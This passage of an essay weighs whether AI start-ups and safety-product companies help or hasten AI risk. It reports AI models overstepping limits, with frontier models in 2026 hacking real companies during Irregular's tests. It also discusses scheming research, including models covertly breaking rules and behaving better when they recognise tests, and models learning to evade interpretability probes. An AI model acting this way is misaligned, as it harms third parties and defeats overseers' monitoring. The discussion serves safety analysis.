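Judging by these numbers, the field's main shortage doesn't seem to be of willing beginners or mentors. Kidd concludes that the field needs more training programmes and more people to found organisations. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if grantmakers had too little money, or if many of the extra applicants weren't good enough. Kidd acknowledges that he has a conflict of interest as a founder in the field, and less evidence than he would like.

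Kidd answers three objections. The first is that the field has too few good ideas to give new organisations much to do. He says several research agendas could already absorb more people, and that a shortage of ideas would be a reason to back many different attempts. The second is that rapid growth would lower the quality of research. Kidd says he doesn't really understand this worry, but replies that programmes and funders can keep their standards high, and that most clever people are still outside the field. The third is that great founders succeed without help. He replies that the start-up incubator Y Combinator has helped some very good companies, and that he might have struggled to expand MATS without the contacts he made at a workshop in the winter of 2021–22.

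His reply about quality is the least convincing. A programme can reject weak applicants, but a new organisation needs experienced people to lead its research, and often has to hire them away from existing ones. Mentor applications may be rising quickly, but someone who can supervise a student for a few months can't necessarily run a research group.

If Kidd is right, people with Ho's experience are more valuable to the field than its customs suggest. This supports learning to run a company, but it doesn't show that founding a narrow-AI company is the best way to learn. Most of the organisations Kidd wants to see more of are training programmes and research groups, and their founders could learn much of what they need by helping to run an existing one. They would contribute to the field while they learned, and wouldn't have to return to it later.

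## What selling AI products teaches about making AI safe

A safety organisation needs a founder who can run it, engineers who can build AI systems that work reliably, and someone who understands how advanced AI fails, including how a model might recognise a test, hide what it is doing or get round the controls on it. People can learn a great deal about management and engineering at an ordinary narrow-AI company, but it is much less clear that they learn anything there about how advanced AI fails.

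### What an ordinary AI product teaches

If a call-answering service handles 100,000 calls a month and gives the wrong refund rules in 1% of them, its engineers have 1,000 mistakes a month to learn from. They can find out within days whether a change has helped. After a few years they will know how to build good tests, keep useful logs, trace a complaint to its cause and limit what the software can do to a customer's account, all of which are skills that safety teams need.

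But the same engineers learn almost nothing about a fault that occurs once in ten million calls. At their volume it would turn up about once in eight years, and they might not notice it. The failures that worry safety researchers most could be this rare, and they could also be hidden. Customer complaints can reveal a wrong refund, but nobody would have a reason to complain about a model that behaves well only when it detects monitoring.

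Many companies don't need to find out why their AI fails, because they rent a frontier developer's model and can switch to the next version if it makes fewer mistakes. Voss had more reason to investigate, because his team had built its own engine and he used his call centres as a testbed for it.

Companies that sell safety products are paid to study failures. Their staff may attack models every day and see several developers' models before release, which academics can seldom do. It is unclear whether what they learn will still apply to much more capable systems.

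### Hobbhahn's case for transfer

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that some of what companies learn from selling AI products will help make AI safe. His argument depends on those lessons transferring both over time and between problems.

Transfer in time means future systems resemble present ones. Hobbhahn expects the first AI able to automate AI research to be a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Developers would train it first on huge amounts of data, then by trial and reward on longer and longer tasks. He expects breakthroughs in memory and in learning after release, but none that change the basic approach.

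If he is right, some tools will carry over better than others. Software for running evaluations hardly depends on how a model works inside, and adapting it later would take much less time than starting from scratch. Monitoring could survive even if models stop reasoning in words people can read, because they would probably still send readable code and commands to other systems. Computer security depends mostly on what a system can reach and who is using it. Hobbhahn expects many interpretability methods to transfer at least in part.

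Transfer between problems means that what many customers want overlaps with what is needed to address severe risks. A bank wants its AI not to leak private information or obey a stranger's malicious instructions. A safety researcher wants to know whether a model that a developer uses internally is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. Hobbhahn accepts that such problems are separate in many ways, but sees two kinds of overlap. Sometimes progress on both problems depends on the same method. For example, a well-calibrated monitor for one kind of failure is easy to adapt to another. In other cases, the solution to the everyday problem directly helps with the severe one, as when limits on what a dishonest employee can access also restrict a misaligned model.

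A large market helps where commercial and safety problems overlap, because a company with thousands of customers sees far more failures than a research group and can test fixes much faster. It can then apply what it learns to the few failures that matter most.

Hobbhahn attaches several conditions to this. The product has to speed up safety more than capabilities, lead to safer use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and make money. There also has to be a clear reason to think it would help with AGI, and improving it for customers has to make the most advanced AI safer too. A call-answering service can make money but would struggle to meet the other conditions.

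He thinks evaluations, monitoring and control, interpretability, red-teaming and computer security are good candidates. He excludes nearly all theoretical work, such as the study of what agents are and mathematical limits on their behaviour, because it has no clear business case and investors would push the organisation towards work that does. He also excludes most governance work, although he can imagine consultancies that advise companies or governments. For research that could earn a small profit but never grow enough for investors, he suggests a non-profit, a small consultancy or a loss-making part of a bigger organisation.

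Even if these products are profitable, Hobbhahn thinks ordinary businesspeople would make them too late. Few people understand the risks well enough to build good tools, and a company that responds only to what customers ask for will start work after something has gone badly wrong.

If work on safety products doesn't transfer to making AI safe, Hobbhahn says, the products are an actively bad idea, because the need to please customers pulls researchers away from more useful work. Such a company would still produce money and experienced managers, but a call-answering service could do that without employing scarce safety researchers. Hobbhahn also warns that even when the work does transfer, companies can be diverted into more profitable products.

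One commenter thinks founders should first build whatever sells, then come back a year later with more capital and a large team to build a safety product, since many successful start-ups change direction at least once. This is close to the general argument for narrow-AI companies, but a year seems optimistic. Ho took eight years to get from recruiting software to Goodfire, and he had to leave his first company to do it.

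### Why today's fixes might not hold

The most serious objection to applying lessons from AI products to AI safety is that much more capable systems may fail in new ways. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI alignment, argues this in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Skills such as planning and reasoning are useful almost everywhere, so a system that gets good enough at them may suddenly become capable in many new areas. Soares sees nothing comparable that would keep its goals in line with what people want. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people clever enough to invent contraception.

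If Soares is right, a safety product could work for years and then fail when it is needed most. Its good record would then do harm, because people would have learned to rely on the product.

Apollo's own research gives a more concrete reason for doubt. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo and OpenAI, tried to train models out of covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). They taught the models to reason about principles against scheming before acting. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the team found that models behave better when they recognise a test. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore disappear outside tests, and a customer couldn't tell how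 much from the two percentages alone.

Soares describes a sudden jump that nobody has observed. Hobbhahn makes his argument about AGI and says it is less clear for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), so the two disagree less than they seem to. The objection also applies to some products more than others. Training a model to behave well is of little use if the model has only learned when to behave. Access controls on a database work whether or not the model is honest, at least until a model is capable enough to get around them. Work on computer security and testing software is therefore more likely to transfer than work on any product that changes how a model behaves.

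### Ought's plan for Elicit

Ought was a non-profit that studied whether people and machines can solve hard problems by splitting them into small steps that someone can check. It built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find scientific papers and extract information from them. Ought wanted to help researchers with Elicit and also to learn from it how to supervise an AI's reasoning.

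Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought explained the connection between AI products and safety in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Training an AI by rewarding good results is risky when nobody can tell whether a result is good, as with a plan that takes twenty years to play out. They preferred systems built from steps that people understand, so that a supervisor can judge the reasoning without waiting for the outcome. Scientists using Elicit want much the same thing, because they need to know where an answer came from.

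For a while this worked. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Justin Reppert and colleagues at Ought had language models answer questions about scientific papers, such as which placebo a medical trial had used. Their program broke the task into steps, such as finding the relevant passages and then writing an answer from them. When an answer was wrong, the researchers used a record of the steps to find the one that had failed, then improved it. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on the placebo question, from 53% to 70% on whether patients had followed their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about computer science papers.

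These are large gains on problems like those Elicit's users face. But the researchers could look up every correct answer, so the experiments couldn't show whether the method catches mistakes when nobody knows the answer, the situation that worried Ought.

In 2023 Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit. It raised $9 million that year and another $22 million in 2025. The business has done well, and many people use its tools for reviewing scientific literature.

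Elicit has had less success in changing how others build AI. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models' reasoning largely by rewarding correct final answers, the approach Stuhlmüller and Byun had warned about. DeepSeek reported that it tried rewarding intermediate steps while developing R1 but ran into too many difficulties. Elicit relies on other companies' models, so it can supervise how its own software combines the models' answers but has no say in how those companies train the models.

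### Goodfire and training on a model's internals

Goodfire sells tools for examining and changing what happens inside a model, so its product is much closer to safety research. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the investment, describes using the tools to shape how models behave and to find out what scientific models have learned. The company says it halved hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in a language model, and found a new class of biological signs of Alzheimer's disease by studying a model built by another company, Prima Mente.

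The method used in the Alzheimer's work may also serve very different problems, because models of biological data and language models are both neural networks, and some of the same techniques work on both. But an advanced language model might mislead the people studying it, which isn't a concern with a biological model. Goodfire could therefore do excellent work for hospitals without learning whether its tools can detect deception.

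The work on hallucinations is more controversial. It uses a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether a claim the model makes is likely to be false. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes turning that estimate into a reward during training, so that the model learns to make fewer claims that the probe flags as likely false.

Critics think developers should use interpretability only to check finished models, not to train them. If a developer trains a model until a lie detector stops flagging lies, the model may have stopped lying or may have learned to lie in ways the detector misses. The developer can no longer use that detector to tell which.

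Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, responds in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that simple versions of the technique do fail in this way. In Goodfire's version, the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model while that copy processes the new model's text. The new model can't earn a reward by rearranging its internal activity, because the probe doesn't read that activity, so it can only change what it writes. According to McGrath, the method kept working through billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

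This removes the most obvious way to cheat, but a model could still learn to make false claims that the frozen copy accepts. People might believe those claims too.

McGrath's broader proposal is to use one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while a developer can use slower tools that need more compute for a final check. He acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, so a model that learned to evade one might evade several. He describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

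Goodfire has defenders outside the company. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by a researcher with a team at Google DeepMind, argues that nobody yet knows how much this kind of training damages interpretability tools, and that researchers should study it to find out. The author doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and so thinks training against one gives up less than critics suppose. They are more worried about repeatedly retraining the probe, which could teach a model to represent information in a form that no probe can read.

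One critic replied that developers tend to use any technique that seems helpful until someone proves it hides problems, which he considers backwards. The author answered that other researchers could easily look for that proof, even if Goodfire didn't. That is true, but they would have to find it before developers came to depend on the technique, and a company selling the technique would have little reason to speed up the search.

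The two sides also disagree about who will pay. A frontier developer could work out the technique itself, and the DeepMind researcher doubts that one would pay more than about $25 million for it. If all five or so potential customers paid that much, Goodfire would receive $125 million, a tenth of its valuation. Its investors presumably expect most of its income to come from other customers, such as scientists or companies that adapt freely available models. If so, those customers' needs will determine much of what Goodfire learns, and the work would reach frontier models mainly if their developers chose to adopt it.

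### Gray Swan and Apollo Research

Gray Swan, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, sells attacks on AI systems and defences against them. In May 2026 it raised $40 million, more than twice the median for American companies at the same stage. Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026) puts that median at $17.4 million.

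Gray Swan (2026) says it appears in 11 recent system cards, the reports developers publish about testing new models, and has more than 20 customers. It claims in the headline of its announcement that every major frontier lab trusts it, but names only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in the text. A citation in a system card shows that a developer used the company's tests, but not that the results delayed a release or changed a model.

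Gray Swan runs a continuous competition in which, it says, more than 15,000 people try to make AI models misbehave. They have produced over a million records of attacks. The company uses these records to train two products, one that automatically attacks a customer's system and one that monitors the system and blocks dangerous behaviour.

Gray Swan learns something that a call-answering service doesn't, because its attackers adapt. When it blocks one trick, thousands of people start looking for another. A defence that survives this has passed a much harder test than coping with ordinary mistakes. Still, these attackers are people outside the system trying to get something out of it, whereas a misaligned model would already be inside, possibly with access to the company's code and some knowledge of how its monitors work.

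Selling to AI developers also makes it harder to stay independent of them. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and leads its safety committee. He is well qualified for both roles, but Gray Swan earns money from OpenAI, which he helps to oversee.

Apollo Research began as a project hosted by another non-profit (fiscal sponsorship). Hobbhahn published his argument alongside the announcement that Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation. It now builds tools for monitoring coding agents and still does research on scheming. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most obvious candidate for a safety product because he expects it to transfer well and to have many buyers, but he says nobody has yet verified this in practice.

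One commenter, who was also thinking of building safety monitors, pointed out that Apollo's product could find realistic examples of misaligned behaviour, which researchers badly need, because coding agents do real work for thousands of companies. But the examples may contain customers' private code. If Apollo can't share them or study them freely, it will learn much less from its customers than the transfer argument assumes.

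Hobbhahn would like funders to let researchers find out whether they have a product before they choose a legal form. A funder could pay for six months of exploration, and the money would become an investment if the team started a company or a donation if it started a non-profit. This would have suited Apollo, which built its research reputation while funded by donations, before it had anything to sell.

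### The tests that reached real companies

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests how well frontier models can hack before their developers release them. It builds imitations of company networks and has a model try to hack them. In 2026 some of these tests went wrong, and models broke into the systems of real companies.

According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests in May. One company happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Gemini entered the other two companies' systems after finding publicly exposed login details through web searches. Google says that the model stopped in all three cases and that Google made sure the companies were told. A Meta model broke into another company's system, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar cases. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's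 explanation that a set-up mistake had left its tests connected to the internet when they should have been cut off.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had made up a company name without noticing that a little-known website already used it. The models stayed inside the simulation in most runs, but in a handful they treated the real website as part of the exercise and attacked it. Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a company that ran 30,000 such simulations would have a 95% chance of at least one such attack.

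Irregular says the break-ins were hard to spot because its models are supposed to hack. Ordinary security software treats nearly everything they do as suspicious, so a real attack doesn't stand out. The company also argues that tests sometimes need internet access, since real attackers have it. It says it switched off the faulty test, made sure the affected parties were told, and now has people review more of what its models do. Dan Lahav, its chief executive, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

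In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist outside the company, objects that Irregular never says how many incidents there were or when it will fix the problems. Irregular also seems to offer three explanations for the clash of names: the engineers made a mistake, the website was too obscure to find, or someone registered it after they had designed the test. Checking names again before each run would help only with the last of these. When the UK government's AI Security Institute had problems in its own tests, it gave the number of incidents and named the models.

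Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that one badly configured test shows a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four developers independently losing control of their models would have shown something about what the models can do. This seems right about the cause. The incident also illustrates why safety companies need ordinary engineering skill. Staff at Irregular, the supplier, knew a great deal about how advanced models hack, but they failed to isolate a test from the internet, failed to agree with customers on how it was set up, and didn't notice for weeks that something had gone wrong. The tests took place in May, and Irregular told the developers in late July.

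Irregular needed two kinds of expertise. An engineer from a bank or a payments company might have insisted on a second barrier between the models and the internet, but she would never have worked with software that looks for a way into other people's systems because it treats this as its job.

Being a business probably made things worse in one respect. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, because its customers are waiting to release a model. It also tests models for several competing developers, so one mistake affected four of them. Relying on a few trusted suppliers saves developers trouble, but it also exposes them all to the same suppliers' errors.

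Irregular believes better use of existing safeguards would have prevented most incidents like these. But it says this may not be true of stronger models, even though it has an interest in selling today's methods.

Investors don't seem to have been put off. Irregular had already raised $80 million. In late September, five days after it confirmed that all four developers' break-ins were part of the same problem, Globes reported in *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) that it was looking for more. Lahav told Bloomberg's conference in November that the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade was very close to zero. Hobbhahn, who names Irregular as a good example of a safety company, thinks it is essential that the leading safety companies genuinely care about extreme risks. Evidently a company can lead the market without believing those risks are as close as he does.

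### Who buys safety, and why

Frontier developers buy tests because a dangerous model could lose them customers and bring lawsuits or new regulation, and because an outside test is more convincing than their own word. But there are few such developers, and they can do much of the testing themselves. For most companies that sell safety products, the larger market is businesses that give AI agents access to their data and want to prevent leaks, fraud and expensive mistakes.

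That market is growing fast. *Rein Security secures USD 25 mln Series A*, in The Paypers, cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on securing AI will reach nearly $4.8 billion in 2027, up 68.7% in a year, and nearly $7.7 billion in 2028. Help Net Security reports that AI security accounted for more than a third of funding deals for the youngest American cybersecurity companies in the third quarter of 2026, and that most of those companies want to secure AI agents.

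Hobbhahn hopes for much more spending on AI safety. He notes that computer security is worth about 5% to 10% of the information technology market and thinks AI safety could take a similar share of the AI market. Even 5% of a trillion-dollar AI market would be $50 billion a year, more than six times Gartner's figure for 2028.

Most of this money pays for protection against people who attack or misuse AI systems. Buyers have less reason to pay for protection against a model that deceives its own developer, since such deception has never hurt them. When one product protects against both, as access controls do, their money still helps. Otherwise, a safety company again has to cross-subsidize, using profits from the popular product to fund the one few people want.

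Young companies must also prove sooner than they used to that people will buy. The same article reports that investors once looked for about $1 million in yearly subscription income before a company's first large funding round, and that a strong candidate now has closer to $3 million. A team of safety researchers will reach that level sooner by selling what companies already want.

Larger companies may then absorb the product. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, the analyst Jonathan Care says he expects some kinds of AI security product to become features of other companies' software. In July 2026 the security companies Cyera and Okta each agreed to buy a start-up that protects AI agents, and Cyera's deal valued its target at $1 billion. Sales like these can make founders rich, but the buyer then decides what the team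 works on, as happened at Robust Intelligence.

Laws can create demand for safety services that customers wouldn't otherwise buy. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly outside audits, even if they would rather not pay for them. Auditors can hire and train staff in advance because they know the work is coming, and founders no longer have to persuade each customer that the danger is real.

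Audits would still have few buyers. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year, the audits would bring in $50 million, enough to employ perhaps 200 people at $250,000 each, a large addition to a field of two or three thousand. But $50 million split among several companies would be too little to interest an investor hoping for another Goodfire, so audits may suit a consultancy or a non-profit better than a start-up.

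An audit law's effect on safety depends on its details. If developers choose their own auditors, an auditor that finds serious problems may lose the contract to one that finds fewer. If the law requires auditors to check only whether a developer has followed its own written policies, they can do the job without learning how the model behaves. The European Union's AI Act treats recruiting software as high-risk but lets most of its makers assess their own compliance, so it creates little work for outside testers. A maker of automated interviews like the one Ho imagined could meet those rules by keeping good records and testing carefully for bias, without learning anything about models that hide their aims.

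## Whether such companies speed up AI development

Even a company that pays for good safety work could do more harm than good if it also brought dangerous AI closer. In the Cold Takes post *What AI companies can do today to help*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky says he would like more time before such AI arrives because alignment research, safety standards and computer security are all at an early stage. He also hopes that more people will come to understand the risks. He fears that if too much money goes into AI too fast, careless companies will race to build it.

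Karnofsky was addressing major AI companies. A call-answering service doesn't build powerful AI, so it could only speed up other people's work. It might publish better methods, pay frontier developers to use their models, attract investors to AI, train engineers whom those developers later hire, or sell the developers tasks for training their models.

### Published methods and model fees

The clearest example of a published method speeding up AI came out of safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI on people's choices between pairs of behaviours, in order to teach it goals that nobody can write down precisely. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models. Human raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network)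 to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI then used the method to make ChatGPT. Someone else would probably have thought of the method, but perhaps not as soon.

An ordinary narrow-AI company seldom publishes anything like this, because its improvements mostly concern its own product and it would rather hide them from competitors. The exceptions are companies that do general research, such as DeepSeek, which grew out of a trading fund and published the training method behind its R1 model.

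Companies that do safety research are also more likely to publish useful methods. AE Studio argues on its website that the alignment methods that survive will be those that also make models more capable, because further improvement of the models will then preserve them. If that is right, its most successful research would also be the most likely to speed up AI. According to *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, a team building AI tools for alignment researchers kept most of its project private because flashy demonstrations could lead others to use the work to advance capabilities. A company that has to advertise its product can't easily keep its work private.

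Almost every company that builds on a frontier developer's model pays for it, but the fees are usually a tiny share of the developer's revenue. Suppose the call-answering service pays 10 cents in model fees for each of its 100,000 monthly calls. That comes to $120,000 a year, or about 0.001% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in yearly sales. Some of that money only covers the computing used to answer the calls. If the service didn't exist, many of its customers would go to a competitor that might well pay the same developer.

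A narrow-AI product can bring a frontier developer much more revenue than a typical customer does. Press reports in August 2025 attributed about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue to two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

### Investors and engineers

The effect on investment is harder to measure. A venture fund that puts $10 million into a call-answering service can't put that money into a frontier developer, so the investment may at first draw money away from capabilities. But if the service succeeds, other investors may back similar companies, which will also pay for models. The developers can then show their investors that demand is growing.

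Most ordinary AI companies, such as call-answering services, probably do little to speed up AI development by persuading investors that AI is valuable. Half of all American venture money in 2025 went to seven or eight companies, and investors on that scale don't need persuading.

Karnofsky argued in early 2023 that it was not too late to worry about AI hype and investment, because people quickly forget a burst of excitement and investment still had plenty of room to grow. Investment has since grown enormously, which supports his second point.

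These companies also train engineers whom frontier developers may hire, as Anthropic hired the Humanloop team. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a coding-tool company, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Developers may therefore value teams from narrow-AI companies highly, although the price also covered the technology.

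Most engineers at such companies have less specialised skills, so a frontier developer could hire similar people elsewhere. Suppose ten of a company's 200 engineers leave to work on capabilities at frontier developers and four leave for safety work. The safety field has only two or three thousand people, while tens of thousands work on capabilities, so safety would grow by a much larger proportion.

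### Mechanize and the market for training tasks

A small company can contribute directly to the most capable models by selling training tasks to AI developers, though an ordinary narrow-AI company doesn't do this. The tasks take place in a reinforcement learning environment, a simulated workplace where a model might have to fix a program or complete a spreadsheet. Software grades the result, and the developer uses the grade as a reward, so the model gets better at this kind of work.

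A company can move into this business from a more ordinary one. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, Fleet first built environments for banks and insurers. Demand from frontier developers then helped raise its sales to $60 million a year, which Fleet calculates by multiplying its latest quarter's sales by four. Investors are also funding competitors such as Bespoke Labs, whose backers include insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, another maker of environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

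Mechanize is the most controversial of these companies. Three former Epoch AI researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded it in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, they want to automate all work and replace human computer work as quickly as possible. Mechanize says it sells environments to the leading AI developers, doesn't train models itself, and is focusing on software engineering for now.

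Mechanize has 30 to 50 employees and raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a $500 million valuation, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. Welcome to the Jungle's *Software Engineer, Mechanize* lists its earlier backers, who include Nat Friedman and Patrick Collison, both of whom had also invested in Conjecture's safety research, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic.

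As soon as the founders announced the company, people worried about AI objected that automating software engineering would automate much of AI research, and that faster research could leave everyone else less time to prepare. Critics also felt that the founders were using knowledge gained at an organisation that safety donors helped to fund. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, posted that the new company seemed to confirm that Epoch's research had been feeding into frontier capabilities work.

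The founders defend Mechanize partly because they expect full automation to produce enormous economic growth and make people much richer. They are also less worried than their critics about AI taking over. In an April 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, another of their investors, Erdil and Besiroglu still thought full automation was decades away. Speeding up AI looks good to someone who thinks the benefits are huge and the danger is small.

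Their other argument is that nobody can prevent full automation. *The future of AI is already written*, their 2025 essay, argues that inventions tend to appear once the necessary earlier technology exists, often from several people independently, and that societies that refuse a powerful technology fall behind those that adopt it. The founders think people can choose only whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

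But the timing matters even if full automation is inevitable, because safety researchers would have ten more years to prepare if it came in 2040 instead of 2030. Developers presumably buy from Mechanize because they expect its tasks to improve their models faster or more cheaply than they could alone.

A better defence is that Fleet, Bespoke Labs and Mercor could supply many of the same tasks if Mechanize closed. That would make Mechanize's effect smaller than you would expect from its sales, but not zero, since another capable supplier gives developers more tasks to choose from and probably lower prices. The founders also can't rely on this defence too heavily while asking investors for a $500 million valuation, which presumably depends on offering something competitors don't.

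### Which companies people object to

The launch of Mechanize prompted the discussion in *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, where Habryka wrote that almost all start-ups are good for the world. He thinks the harmful ones are a small group that bet on building very powerful general AI or on speeding up AI research. He approves of companies that make pictures and music with AI, such as Midjourney and Suno, but concedes that they may attract investment, which could make them harmful overall.

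He also explains why people worried about AI so often start the wrong kind of company. They take general AI and automated AI research seriously before most people do, so when they look for a way to make money, their unusual knowledge leads them towards those technologies. This explanation fits Mechanize very well, as well as AIM's conclusion that founding to give works best for people building on the frontiers of AI.

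The commenter who ended up condemning only general-purpose frontier companies makes a similar distinction. One participant reports hearing a third view, that any AI start-up is bad because it increases investment and so brings AGI closer. This view treats Midjourney and Mechanize as doing the same kind of harm, even though only Mechanize sells training tasks to frontier developers. The view is hard to refute completely, because almost any successful company adds a little to investors' confidence, but the evidence that ordinary companies have a large effect is weak.

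AE Studio replies in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* that any extra acceleration would be negligible because far more researchers already work on capabilities than on alignment. It adds that safety-minded companies might attract money and staff that would otherwise go to companies that ignore alignment, so they might not speed up AI development overall.

AE Studio also cites its survey, in which most alignment researchers rejected a ban on alignment work that might advance capabilities. It recruited about 125 researchers by posting on two online forums and offering to donate $40 for each eligible respondent, according to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The respondents had mistakenly expected their colleagues to see alignment and capabilities as incompatible. AE Studio infers that most respondents think alignment research contributes too little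 to capabilities to matter.

Respondents could also have disagreed because they think the research speeds up AI but is worth it. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so most were concerned about its pace. About 60% had been in the field for less than two years. The question was also about alignment research, which a call-answering service doesn't do. The survey is decent evidence that alignment researchers don't want a blanket ban on work that might help capabilities, but it provides very little evidence about start-ups.

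### Whether a company can be too small to matter

A company that is too small to affect capabilities can still be large enough to affect safety, because the safety field is far smaller and the same amount of money makes a much bigger difference there. AE Studio's reply therefore doesn't imply that such a company is also too small to help safety, though it may seem to.

Estimates of the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending vary. A defender of safety start-ups cites 250 to 1, which is near the low end of the range in Globaia's *Faster Than Oversight*. That range runs from 200 to 1 up to 1,200 to 1, depending on whether the count includes all of the big technology companies' capital spending and the safety teams inside AI companies. Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* puts capabilities spending at $200 billion to more than $600 billion a year and safety spending at $0.1 billion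 to $0.2 billion. That safety figure comes from a 2023 estimate and is now far too low. Dividing Lee's capabilities range by the roughly $1.5 billion of safety grants expected in 2026 gives a ratio between about 130 to 1 and 400 to 1, though capabilities spending has probably grown too.

The imbalance is in staff as well as money. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people working on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That is lower than the estimate of two to three thousand people in the field, but both are a tiny fraction of the workforce building AI.

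At a ratio of 250 to 1, $1.5 billion a year of safety spending corresponds to $375 billion a year of capabilities spending. If progress is proportional to spending, a company that adds $50 million to capabilities makes dangerous AI arrive 0.013% of a year sooner, or about 1.2 hours. The safety field loses that much working time, which is worth $200,000 at $1.5 billion a year. If the same company gives $1 million to safety, the gift is worth five times what the field loses.

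| Capabilities dollars per safety dollar | Safety work lost to a $50 million push | Value of a $1 million gift compared with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $250,000 | 4 times |
| 250 | $200,000 | 5 times |
| 1,200 | about $42,000 | 24 times |

So AE Studio's reply can be consistent, but only for a company that adds to safety work. If the founder of the call-answering service never contributes to that work, even a tiny speedup in AI development leaves safety slightly worse off.

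Lee uses the same reasoning to defend an appeal for more government spending on alignment. By Lee's figures, adding $1 billion to each field would increase safety spending by 500% to 1,000%, but capabilities spending by no more than 0.5%. One commenter objected that it isn't clear money can buy safety, and that spending more would obviously speed up AI. Another asked what the money would pay for. Lee replied that trying many ideas is worthwhile when nobody knows which will work, but acknowledged that alignment funding might have to quadruple to match the effect of halving capabilities funding. On that assumption, the $1 million gift is worth about two and a half times the loss instead of five times.

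The sum also leaves out the delay between the company's effect on AI development and the founder's gift. The company starts paying for models and attracting investors years before she can sell her shares. If she gives the $1 million after eight years, and each year brings a 10% chance that the gift comes too late, its expected value falls to $430,000, about twice the loss. At 25% a year, it falls to $100,000, half the loss. Someone who expects dangerous AI very soon therefore has less reason to accept the trade.

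Some preparation also takes time that money can't replace. A legislature may need several years to understand a new danger and agree on a law, however many researchers a donor hires. Losing a month is therefore worse than losing that month's research budget.

The assumption most likely to fail is that every dollar added to capabilities spending has an average effect. Mercor's sales could have a much larger effect than the same money spent on average capabilities work, because developers pay for specialists and training tasks when they expect the resulting improvement to be worth more than the price, and the improvement may reach every customer of a frontier model. At 250 to 1, Mercor's $5 million for safety research would offset $1.25 billion of average capabilities spending, but it would offset a smaller amount of sales that have this larger effect.

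One influential product can reverse the result in the same way. If a company's success persuades investors to put another $1 billion into frontier developers, the loss to the safety field is $4 million, four times the gift. ChatGPT had this kind of influence on a far larger scale. OpenAI built it mostly from technology it already had, yet its success led competitors to rush out their own chatbots.

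An ordinary company is very unlikely to speed up AI development much. But most of the money that founders make comes from a few enormous successes, and those are also the companies most likely to attract investors or spend heavily on models. Of a hundred start-ups, 98 might have a negligible effect and two a large one, and the same two might provide most of the donations. Adding up the donations from the successful companies while judging the harm by the typical one would therefore be misleading.

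A commenter in the "Net Positive" discussion suggested limiting this danger by having a start-up sell someone the right to buy it for $1 billion, so that its owners would gain nothing from making it worth more. But this would also remove the largest donations. When another commenter compared the idea with OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, the reply was that the cap had the opposite effect, because investors who can earn up to 100 times their money still want the company to aim for returns at least that high.

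### Whether Anthropic hastened the race

Anthropic develops frontier models, so it affects the pace of AI much more, and more directly, than a call-answering service does. Its critics think it helped start the race that its founders wanted to avoid.

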